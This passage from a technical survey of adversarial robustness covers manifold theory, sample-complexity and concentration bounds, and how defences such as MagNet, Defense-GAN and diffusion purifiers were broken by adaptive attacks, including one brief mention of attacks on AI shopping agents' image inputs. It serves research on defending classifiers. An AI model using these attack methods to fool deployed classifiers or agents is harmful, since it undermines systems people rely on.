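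A detector that measures an image's distance from the surface needs only the easier kind of knowledge, while Meng and Chen's definition of natural images needs the harder kind because it requires "non-negligible" probability. The theorem gives the error a model can tolerate, but not the number of images needed to get the error that low. It also assumes a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere, which the measurements on photographs make doubtful.

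### Robust learning can need more data

A classifier can do well on ordinary images without recovering the surface, but resisting attacks may take more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that it does for a simple distribution with two classes, whose typical images are θ and −θ. To produce an image, one picks a class by tossing a coin, takes its typical image and adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each of the D values.

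Suppose D = 3,072, every value in θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4, so that the noise hides the class in any single value. A learner sees one image from the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier, which assigns an image to the first class if the weighted total is positive. For new images from that class, the total averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 940, so the classifier gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong.

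Suppose an attacker changes every value by 0.5, half the distance from its typical level to zero. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 3.29, so the attack lowers the total by 0.5 × 3.29 × 3,072, or about 5,050. The average total falls to about −2,000, and the classifier misclassifies about 98% of the attacked images. Averaging several examples removes noise from the weights but keeps θ. The classifier gets about 26% of attacked images wrong with 4 examples and almost none wrong with 16.

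Schmidt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When σ is a small multiple of D^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy of 99%, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√D, whatever the algorithm. An attacker who has seen the same examples can compute the best available estimate of θ, subtract it from images of one class and add it to images of the other. The examples then provide no way to tell the two classes apart, so any algorithm can only guess. When there are few examples, the evidence is so noisy that the best estimate of θ stays close to zero, and the change fits within the budget.

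The attacker in this proof makes the same change to every image in a class, so the proof also applies when there is no attacker but the typical image of each class has shifted by up to ε since training. In the worst case, a small difference between two data sources does as much harm as an attack.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is pure black or pure white and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. It is also enough for robust accuracy, because rounding each pixel to black or white before classifying undoes any change smaller than half the range. MNIST is close to this model, and rounding helped there too.

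The theorem doesn't establish how many images are enough for CIFAR-10. √3,072 is only about 55, but the formula multiplies it by ε² and an unknown constant. The model also treats the images in each class as noisy copies of one typical image, which real photographs are not. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may be less noisy than their model assumes, or that a network's design may contain useful prior knowledge about images.

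The experiments in "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" are better evidence about real data than its theorems. The paper reports training networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with over 600,000 training images. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

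Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly every attacked training image but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. About half of the resistance it had learned on the 50,000 training images disappeared on other images from the same collection. Later defences have tried to close this gap with extra or generated images.

### How little the training images cover

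Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a geometric reason why resistance may not carry over. To be robust, a classifier has to be right on the whole tube around the surface, meaning every image within ε of some natural image. Adversarial training only uses images within ε of a training image, which form a ball around each one. They prove that when the L2 norm measures distance, and ε is no larger than the surface's reach, the share of the tube inside these balls is at most roughly

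(2π / (D − d))^(d/2) × ε^d × n / (volume of the surface)

For a fixed number of images n and dimension d, this share goes to zero as D grows.

A flat surface with 10 dimensions in MNIST's 784-dimensional space has 774 directions leading away from it, so nearly all the volume of the tube of points within ε of the surface is close to the tube's outer edge. Half of it is more than 0.999ε from the surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, a training image on the surface can be within ε of such a point only if it is almost directly beneath it, no more than about 0.04ε to the side. If the training images form a regular grid just dense enough for every natural image to be within ε of one of them, the exact version of the bound shows that the balls of radius ε around them still cover at most about three billionths of the tube.

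This result limits only what adversarial training *guarantees*. A network also has to give an answer outside the balls, and that answer is often right. The CIFAR-10 network above resisted attacks on 47% of test images, although few of those images can have been within ε of a training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image, can be right on the whole tube with far fewer examples. For two parallel flat surfaces, a method that is only guaranteed to be right inside balls needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as nearest-neighbour, which is 32 times for d = 10 and 8,192 times for d = 26.

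The nearest-neighbour method does better because each training image determines the label of every point closer to it than to any other training image. The region containing these points, called a Voronoi cell, extends far from the surface when the sample is dense. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proposes using Voronoi cells instead of balls in adversarial training.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the decision boundary that tolerates the largest L∞ changes can be poor at tolerating L2 changes. In their example, where the two classes lie on concentric spheres, the best L2 boundary is halfway between the spheres, while the best L∞ boundary comes within a distance of order 1/√D of the inner one. Other researchers had found that the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, trained against L∞ attacks, fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks, and attributed this to overfitting.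 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do.

### Distributions on which no classifier is safe

More data would help with all of these problems, but on some distributions even unlimited data would not be enough. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset of points on spheres in many dimensions. They proved an upper bound on the average distance from a point to the nearest misclassified point, which depends on the error rate but not on the kind of classifier. The networks they trained came close to this bound. On this dataset, even a small error rate is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small changes in its input.

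The cause is a phenomenon called concentration of measure. In some spaces, any region that contains a noticeable share of the probability is close to nearly everything else. The simplest case is a distribution in which each pixel value independently follows a standard bell curve. If a classifier errs on a share α of images, the share within an L2 distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

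where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to z = −2.33. With ε = 2, z rises to −0.33 and the share becomes 37%. With ε = 4 it is 95%. In 3,072 dimensions a typical image has a length of about 55, so an attacker who may change images by 7% of their length succeeds on 95% of them. The error rate is still only 1% without an attacker.

The inequality becomes an equality when the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Any other arrangement of the same number of errors is at least as bad, so a training method can improve on the bound only by making fewer errors. The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

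### Measuring concentration on the two datasets

Natural images do not follow independent bell curves, so researchers have tried to measure their concentration from samples by looking for a region that contains at least a share α of the images but has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If a classifier's errors filled exactly this region, its adversarial risk would be the share of images in the region or within ε of it. Adversarial risk is 100% minus robust accuracy, provided that changes of up to ε don't alter an image's true class.

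*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) draws boxes around dense clusters of images and uses everything outside the boxes as the error region. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searches among half-spaces instead. For example, all images below a certain average brightness form a half-space. Suppose the errors are the darkest 5% of images, and average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an illustrative figure). A change of 8/255 per pixel can move the average by at most 0.031, so only the darkest 7.5% or so of images are in the error region or can be moved into it.

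Each entry below gives the share of test images in the error region, then the share in the region or within L∞ distance ε of it.

| Dataset and ε | Minimum error rate assumed | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1% | 1.23%, then 3.64% | 1.22%, then 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 1.15%, then 7.24% | 1.25%, then 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 5.72%, then 8.13% | 5.14%, then 5.28% |
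| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 5.94%, then 18.13% | 5.22%, then 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 5.28%, then 28.83% | 5.19%, then 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimate of unavoidable adversarial risk fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. A small part of the fall comes from the size of the regions, which was 5.94% in the earlier work and 5.22% in the later. The rest comes from the risk that concentration adds, which fell from 12.2 percentage points to 1.1.

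Only the search changed, not the images. Apart from sampling error, any region a search finds shows that a risk that low is possible, but a better search might find a lower one. The unavoidable risk is therefore at least the assumed 5% and at most 6.3%. The half-space method is probably close to the truth for bell-curve data. On an artificial distribution where the correct answer was 25.95%, it gave 26.4%, while the box method gave 89.8%.

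These figures apply to classifiers with an error rate of at least 5%, but robust classifiers usually make more mistakes than that. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues had a clean error rate of 12.7% and an adversarial risk of about 53%. Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated their search with a minimum error rate of 12.7% and got 29.2%, so even their looser method left almost 24 points that concentration could not explain.

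On MNIST, the network by Mądry and colleagues had an adversarial risk of 10.7% at ε = 0.3. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated a limit of 8.3% for classifiers with a similar error rate and concluded that the network was near it. The better search, which used half-spaces, gave an estimate of 1.75% for a slightly lower error rate, so the network is far from the limit. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets.

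### Taking labels into account

A classifier that errs exactly on the darkest 5% of images would be strange. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these searches ignore the labels, so shuffling all the labels in CIFAR-10 wouldn't change the estimates. For data made of two bell-shaped clusters, they prove that the best region to put the errors in is at the far end of one cluster, among points that almost any method would classify correctly, whereas real classifiers tend to make mistakes near the boundary between classes.

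To make the search more realistic, they used CIFAR-10H, which contains labels that many people gave to the CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each image's uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If 90% choose the official label, cat, and 8% choose dog, the score is 1 − 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.18. Scores range from 0, where everyone chooses the official label, to 2, where everyone chooses the same other label.

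The average score is below 0.1 for all test images, but it was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust models got wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for error regions with an average score of at least 0.17. They estimate that classifiers with a clean error rate of at least 8% can reach a robust accuracy of at most about 82% at 8/255. Without the labels, the estimate was 90%. The best model they compared, with a clean error rate of about 8%, reached 66%.

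An 82% robust accuracy means an adversarial risk of 18%. This is close to the 2019 figure only by coincidence, because the earlier estimate assumed a minimum error rate of 5% and placed no condition on the labels. The new limit is also provisional. Zhang and Evans built their regions from cubes and searched with a rule of thumb, so a better search could raise the 82%. The threshold of 0.17 describes the mistakes of existing models, and it might not apply to a future model that did better on ambiguous pictures. Still, their estimate makes it more plausible that part of the vulnerability comes from pictures that people also find ambiguous.

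### Which assumptions a dataset can test

All of these results depend on assumptions about a distribution that nobody can inspect directly.

| Result | What it assumes | What a dataset can show |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate for recovering a surface | Smooth closed surface of one dimension, reach above a fixed value, fairly even sampling, perpendicular noise of limited size | Whether dimension seems to vary; that reach is small, but not that it is large |
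| Location is easier to learn than density | Smooth closed surface of one dimension, positive density everywhere on it | Whether dimension seems to vary, but not whether thinly populated parts are empty |
| Robust learning needs more examples | Two classes with bell-curve noise around opposite typical images | That real images don't fit the model; how robust accuracy grows with more data |
| Balls cover little of the tube | Surface of low dimension, ε no larger than its reach | How close the training images are to each other, but not the surface's volume |
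| Limits from concentration | A correct label for every image, a minimum error rate | An upper estimate of the unavoidable risk, for images from the same source |

Reach is the hardest of these properties to check. It depends on where the surface bends most sharply or where two of its sheets come closest. A sample that contains such a place can prove that the reach is small, but if the sample doesn't contain one, it may still exist among images nobody collected. Genovese and colleagues also warn that their assumption about noise is critical and that other kinds of noise lead to quite different rates. Testing that assumption would require separating each photograph into a point on the surface and an error, and nobody knows where the surface is.

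Concentration is easier to check because it doesn't require a surface. Prescott and colleagues prove that the half-space estimate converges to within an error of δ once the number of images reaches a constant times D log D / δ². For CIFAR-10 and an error of one percentage point, that is about 250 million images if the constant is 1. In practice, the estimates came within a percentage point of the correct value on artificial data after about 1,000 examples, and changed little on CIFAR-10 after several thousand.

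These checks compare one part of CIFAR-10 with another, so they can't show whether the 6.3% estimate also holds for photographs from a phone.

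## Defences that learn natural images from a dataset, and the attacks on them

Nobody can check most of these theorems' assumptions on real photographs, but researchers can build a defence on those assumptions and test whether attackers get past it. Such a defence fits a model to MNIST or CIFAR-10, treats the model as a description of natural images, and rejects or repairs inputs that don't match it. MagNet, for which Meng and Chen wrote their definition of natural images, does both.

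### How MagNet works

Meng and Chen think that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong for two reasons. An input may be far from the manifold, like a picture with no digit in it, and the classifier must still assign it a class, or it may be close to the manifold but in a region where the classifier generalises poorly. Their defence, MagNet, uses a detector to reject far inputs and a reformer to repair near ones, both based on autoencoders.

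One half of an autoencoder turns the image x into an internal code, and the other half turns the code back into an image, ae(x). Meng and Chen trained theirs to make the difference between x and ae(x) small on the training images, and never showed it an attacked image. They then used the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

as an estimate of how far an input is from the manifold.

Suppose images have only two pixels, which are equally bright in every training image, and the autoencoder has learned to replace each pixel with the average of the two. It returns the natural image (0.6, 0.6) unchanged. If an attacker changes this image to (0.8, 0.4), the autoencoder returns (0.6, 0.6), and the reconstruction error is about 0.28 in the L2 norm. A detector with a threshold of 0.2 rejects the input. A threshold of 0.3 lets it through, but the reformer undoes the attack by giving the classifier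 (0.6, 0.6). If the attacker changes the image to (0.8, 0.8) instead, the error is zero and the reformer changes nothing.

Meng and Chen set the threshold by running the autoencoder on images they had held back from the same dataset. They let each MNIST detector reject 0.1% of these images and the corresponding CIFAR-10 detector reject 0.5%.

On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for ae(x) and reject the input if they differ too much. The classifier is often so confident in one class that these differences are too small to detect, so they first divided its raw scores by 10 or 40. For example, if the two highest scores are 30 and 20 (illustrative numbers), the second class has a probability of about 0.00005. Dividing the scores by 10 raises this to about 0.27, which makes small changes in the scores easier to detect. They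 allowed each detector to reject 1% of the held-back images.

The stand-in dataset's training images determine what the autoencoder can copy, its held-back images set the threshold, and its test images are used to measure false alarms and as starting points for the attacks. Suppose some natural images in the two-pixel world have pixels of different brightness, but the dataset contains none of them. MagNet would reject or alter these images, and none of its tests would show this.

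The autoencoders do little to enforce a surface of few dimensions. The internal layers of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder contain 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, as many as the image. One of the two MNIST autoencoders reduces each image to 588 numbers, and the other expands it to 2,352. Most estimates of the surface's dimension for the digit 1 were far lower, between 8 and 15. A network with such large internal layers could learn to copy any input, natural or not, and then every reconstruction error would be zero. Meng and Chen discouraged this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the training images, but a low reconstruction error is still weak evidence that an image lies on a particular surface.

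### MagNet's results and its defeat

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters, a setting they call a black-box attack. On MNIST, MagNet was more than 99% accurate against nine of ten such attacks and 92% accurate against the other. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ranged from 76% to 100%.

A rejected attack counts as a correct answer in these scores, so MagNet could do better on attacked images than on ordinary ones. It scored 100% against one CIFAR-10 attack but only 86.8% on unaltered test images. Some of the attacks were also very weak. One changed each MNIST pixel by at most 0.005, a fiftieth of the change in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, and the unprotected classifier still got 96.8% of those images right.

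The reformer failed on every image against a white-box attacker. Meng and Chen thought this nearly unavoidable, and proposed making the defence unpredictable. They trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, with a penalty for resembling each other, and picked one at random as the reformer. They tested this against a grey-box attacker, who knew everything except the parameters. The test left out the detectors because the attack they used could handle only one network.

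MagNet's accuracy in this test was a little over 80%. It was practically zero when MagNet picked the autoencoder the attacker had prepared the image for, and about 92.5% when it picked any of the other seven, which averages to 81% over all eight. If MagNet picked afresh for each input, an attacker who kept submitting such images would succeed about once in five tries. Meng and Chen also didn't test an attacker who prepares one image to fool all eight autoencoders.

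Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested an attacker who has no access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the 16 the defender would use. They then searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong label after each of their reformers, while keeping the image below their detectors' thresholds. They set these thresholds to reject 1% of natural images, rather than the defender's 0.1%, to leave some margin. The attacks also worked against the defender's autoencoders.

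Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can get past MagNet without knowing it is there. They attacked the undefended classifier with a method that also penalises the total size of the pixel changes (the L1 norm). The method resets small changes to zero and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. They couldn't reproduce the strong results in the MagNet paper with their own copy of the defence. Even an attack that MagNet resists, according to that paper, got past their copy up to 52% of the time on CIFAR-10.

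| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, without and with MagNet | 99.4%, 99.1% | 90.6%, 86.8% |
| Success of the grey-box attack with 32 autoencoders | 99% | 100% |
| Average L2 change it needed, without and with MagNet | 1.64, 2.25 | 0.30, 0.45 |
| Success of the best L1-based attack, unaware of MagNet | 90% | 80% |

An L2 change of 0.45 on a CIFAR-10 image is equivalent to moving every value by about two of the 255 brightness levels, which nobody would notice. On MNIST, a change of 2.25 is equivalent to about 20 levels per pixel. MagNet forced attacks to make changes 37% larger on CIFAR-10 and 50% larger on MNIST, but it hardly ever prevented them.

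The grey-box attackers needed no natural images beyond the public CIFAR-10 dataset. Anyone can download it and train an autoencoder similar to MagNet's, so what the defender had learned about natural images was not secret. MagNet's detectors also accepted the successful adversarial images as natural.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a defence whose network learns to repair attacked images. The repairs moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

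Meng and Chen had written that they couldn't rule out that MagNet did well only because the attacks of the time were too weak.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten other detectors from seven papers in the same way. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker's changes to the images remained invisible.

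The detector that did best on MNIST, kernel density estimation, is a direct attempt to estimate from a dataset how natural an image is. It reads off the numbers h(x) in the classifier's last hidden layer and compares them with those for the training images s in the class that the classifier has chosen:

score(x) = average over s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

A training image with nearly the same numbers adds almost 1 to the average, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The constant σ sets how close an image must be to count as near. The detector rejects images with a low average. On MNIST, it raised the average L2 change an attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough that people begin to notice something wrong with the digit.

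On CIFAR-10 the defence was useless, even against an attacker who didn't know about it. In 80% of cases, it gave the attacked image a higher score for naturalness than the original.

This is probably because an attack on a classifier works by changing these same numbers. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) examined pictures of cats that an attacker had altered so that a classifier would label them as dogs. In the layers near the output, these pictures lay close to ordinary pictures of dogs.

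The attacker doesn't need much data to imitate the detector on MNIST and learn what it will accept. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%, and the attack still succeeded with changes no larger than before.

Other detectors showed the same difference between the datasets. A network trained to recognise attacked images caught 98% of strong attacks on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. On CIFAR-10, it could catch 70% only by also rejecting 40% of natural images. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner conclude that nobody should evaluate a defence on MNIST alone.

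A statistical test for whether two collections of images come from the same distribution detected no difference between natural and attacked CIFAR-10 images, even with 10,000 images. The test was an approximation, so it could have missed a difference, but a detector that has to judge images one at a time faces a harder task.

Randomness helped more than any model of natural images. One detector randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. This made the change an attack needed to make to a CIFAR-10 image about five times larger, but the change was still invisible and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

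### Whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

These attacks cast doubt on the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold "with high probability", but they can't refute it, because nobody knows where the manifold of photographs is. Experimenters can test the claim on artificial data whose manifold they know.

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The manifold here is the two spheres, and every point on a sphere is equally likely. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it by moving a point in small steps that raised the loss, rescaling the point after each step to return it to its sphere. The attack found errors on the manifold itself. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest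 error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close to correctly classified points. It multiplies the square of each of the 500 coordinates by a coefficient, adds up the results, and classifies the point as outer if the total exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can instead move a point on the inner sphere towards an axis whose coefficient is, say, 1.2. If the point lies entirely along that axis, its total is 1.2, and the network misclassifies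 it as outer.

These errors aren't inevitable. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned correct values for all 500 coefficients. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, attacked or not, after modest training. In 500 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so two points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. Two points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. If two points are linked whenever the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form a dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A small change to a new point doesn't alter which of the two groups it belongs to.

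This reply shows that the weakness came from the networks, not from the spheres. But the method works because one class is packed more tightly than the other, and we have no reason to expect that of cats and dogs. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that the networks overfitted locally, although the data contain no noise to fit. Under either explanation, a network can score almost perfectly on the true distribution and still misclassify points on the manifold that an attacker can find.

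Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for such errors in pictures in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They made a dataset called FONTS by using a program to randomly shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the picture, so the researchers knew the manifold exactly.

They first ran an ordinary attack that could change any pixel. When they searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked picture, it was nearly always the original picture, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They found the same with handwritten letters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each letter using its 50 nearest neighbours.

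This supports Meng and Chen's claim for ordinary attacks, but it is little evidence of anything specific to attacks. Harmless random noise also moves an image off a six-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions almost at a right angle, with only about 9% of the noise's length along the surface.

Stutz and colleagues then attacked the six numbers instead of the pixels, so every result was another letter from the same process. They still found errors, but with more difficulty. For real images they had to learn the manifold, so they trained a generative model for each class and altered the internal code from which it produces an image. The resulting images differed from the originals in ways that make sense to people, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail.

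As the training set grew, errors on the manifold became rarer along with ordinary test errors, but attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often as before unless the experimenters used adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are failures to generalise.

A learned manifold may differ from the true one. The researchers acknowledge that some of their altered letters look wrong and that most of their altered photographs of faces were not very realistic. The evidence for errors on the manifold is therefore strong for artificial data, fairly good for handwriting, and weak for photographs.

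Meng and Chen's definition would count all of these as ordinary test errors, because the images lie inside N_t. But the attackers found them deliberately, by following the slope of the loss. On the spheres, this method found errors where 20 million random tests had found no errors.

### Purification with generative models

After MagNet, several groups tried the same approach with better models of natural images. In purification, a generative model replaces each input with a similar image that fits the distribution it learned, and the classifier receives only the replacement.

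Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and training pits it against a second network that tries to tell these images from real ones. For an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z) to the classifier. The search starts from several random values of z and improves each one step by step. If G can produce only digits, the classifier never sees anything else.

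Samangouei and colleagues argue that natural images should pass through almost unchanged if the generator's distribution matches that of the data. They trained G on the classifier's own training set, so the data were again the stand-in dataset. If that set had no 7s with a bar through them, the defence would change a barred 7 into something else. They tested Defense-GAN on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of equally small greyscale pictures of clothes, but not on CIFAR-10. These tests are weak evidence about photographs, because the ten detectors performed so differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

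The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that attackers can use generative models too. If an attacker generates a misleading image from scratch, there is no added disturbance for Defense-GAN to remove. The misclassified images that Stutz and colleagues found on the manifold pose the same problem, because a purifier that has learned the manifold will return them unchanged.

Diffusion models later replaced GANs in much of this work. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then has a diffusion model remove it. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the model should fill in natural detail. The noisy image is

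√α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

where α is close to 1 if there is little noise. In theory, the probability that the purifier returns the image x′ is proportional to

p(x′) × exp(−α‖x′ − x‖² / 2(1 − α))

The first factor favours natural images and the second favours images close to the input, so the result should be a natural image that resembles the input. With α = 0.9 (an illustrative value), the second factor gives a weight of 0.011 to an image at an L2 distance of 1 from the input, and about 0.00000002 to one at a distance of 2. But p is the true density of natural images, and the purifier can only approximate it with a network trained on a dataset such as CIFAR-10.

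### Re-evaluating diffusion purification

Early tests made these defences look strong, partly because they are hard to attack properly. An attacker normally computes how the classifier's output changes with each pixel. With DiffPure, this means working backwards through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. One shortcut is to assume that the purifier returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean image. It works much worse against diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably, so a defence may survive this attack without being secure.

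Better attacks lowered the measured accuracy of diffusion-based defences in stages. *DiffAttack* (2023) worked backwards through the denoising in segments and beat earlier attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that uses full gradients, averaged over many random draws of the noise. On 512 random CIFAR-10 test images, DiffPure's accuracy was 90.49% on unaltered images and 45.83% on attacked ones. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 45.83% figure in concluding that researchers had overestimated the robustness gains from diffusion models.

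Most tests also purified each attacked image only once. Purification adds random noise, so the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. If an image fools the classifier on 20% of attempts, a single test will usually count as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified this flaw and proposed counting an attack as successful if any of several purifications fails.

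Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, kept this stricter count and corrected errors in how earlier attackers had computed gradients. In some earlier code, for example, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. With these corrections, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%, and ordinary attacks did better than several designed specifically for diffusion models.

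Kassis and colleagues dispute the idea that diffusion models project attacked images onto the natural manifold. They prove that an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole defence in effect steers the denoising, so the purifier itself produces the misleading image. The theorem describes what such an attack optimises but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, so the evidence against purification is mainly experimental.

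They also tried to repair the defence by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. This helped against attacks within the usual perturbation budgets, but not against smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. Suppose the purifier adds noise of 0.2 to each pixel. A change of 0.02 to one pixel is lost in that noise. But if the attacker brightens a block of 100 pixels by 0.02 each, the noise in the block's average brightness is only 0.02, so the change is much easier to preserve. Photographs contain many gentle variations in brightness like this, and a good denoiser is supposed to keep them. Even with the vote, robust accuracy under this attack was about 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

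This result isn't directly comparable with the 17.19% because the smooth attack is limited by a measure of how similar two images look to people, not by one of the usual norms (*TARO*, 2026). The same paper reports 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, and presents a new purifier that does substantially better. The new purifier's designers ran that test themselves, as Meng and Chen did for MagNet. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences often look more robust than they are until someone tries an attack designed for them.

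*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also compares how purifiers respond to many small changes around an image. The purifiers rarely restored the response to the original image. More often they smoothed the attacker's changes or turned them in a consistent direction. They therefore achieved less than a projection onto the manifold would, and an attacker can exploit the consistent response.

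Knowing the defence also helps attackers on images very different from those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that look at pages from online shops. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker did, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The first test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be chance.

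### Three causes of failure

A defence of this kind can fail because its model describes the dataset badly, because the dataset leaves out some natural images, or because an attacker searches for the model's mistakes. The experiments can partly distinguish these causes, which need different remedies.

A poor model of natural images should miss some attacks even when the attacker ignores the defence. MagNet's autoencoders failed in this way against the L1-based attack, and so did kernel density estimation on CIFAR-10. Wang, Miller and Kesidis found that ordinary GAN detectors also often miss an attacker's changes. They got better results against attackers who ignore the defence by training a GAN that takes the class into account, and report that the quality of the learned model limits how well detection works.

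Gaps in the dataset would cause a defence to raise false alarms on genuine images from elsewhere and to repair them badly. None of these experiments tested for such errors, because the attacks and the accuracy tests all used images from the same collection as the training data. MagNet lost 3.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10's own test images, so it would probably lose more on other photographs. But gaps in the dataset can't explain why the attacks succeeded, since every attack started from an image the dataset represented well.

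The spheres experiment isolates the effect of the attacker's search. The network was trained on 50 million points from the true distribution and made no mistakes on random tests, but the attack still worked. Diffusion purifiers are a less clear case, because a perfect model of p(x) might have resisted some of the attacks that broke them. Their models were good on average, but the attacker searched for inputs on which they did badly.

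Even a perfect purifier, which moved every input to the nearest natural image, would not fix the classifier's mistakes on natural images. An attacker could still submit a natural image that the classifier gets wrong, or an input that the purifier would turn into such an image.

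## Experiments that change the dataset and measure robustness again

Some of the broken detectors had worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training shows a similar gap. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 8/255, about a tenth of the 0.3 allowed on MNIST. Without an attacker, the accuracies of the best networks for the two datasets differed by less than three percentage points.

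The gap might exist because animals and vehicles are harder to recognise than digits, or because the two datasets have different pixel values. To find out, Ding, Lui and colleagues altered the images without changing what they show (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019). They then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on images altered in the same way.

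### Raising the contrast of CIFAR-10

Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, while CIFAR-10 values cover the whole range. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST with an operation called saturation, which replaces each value x with

sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

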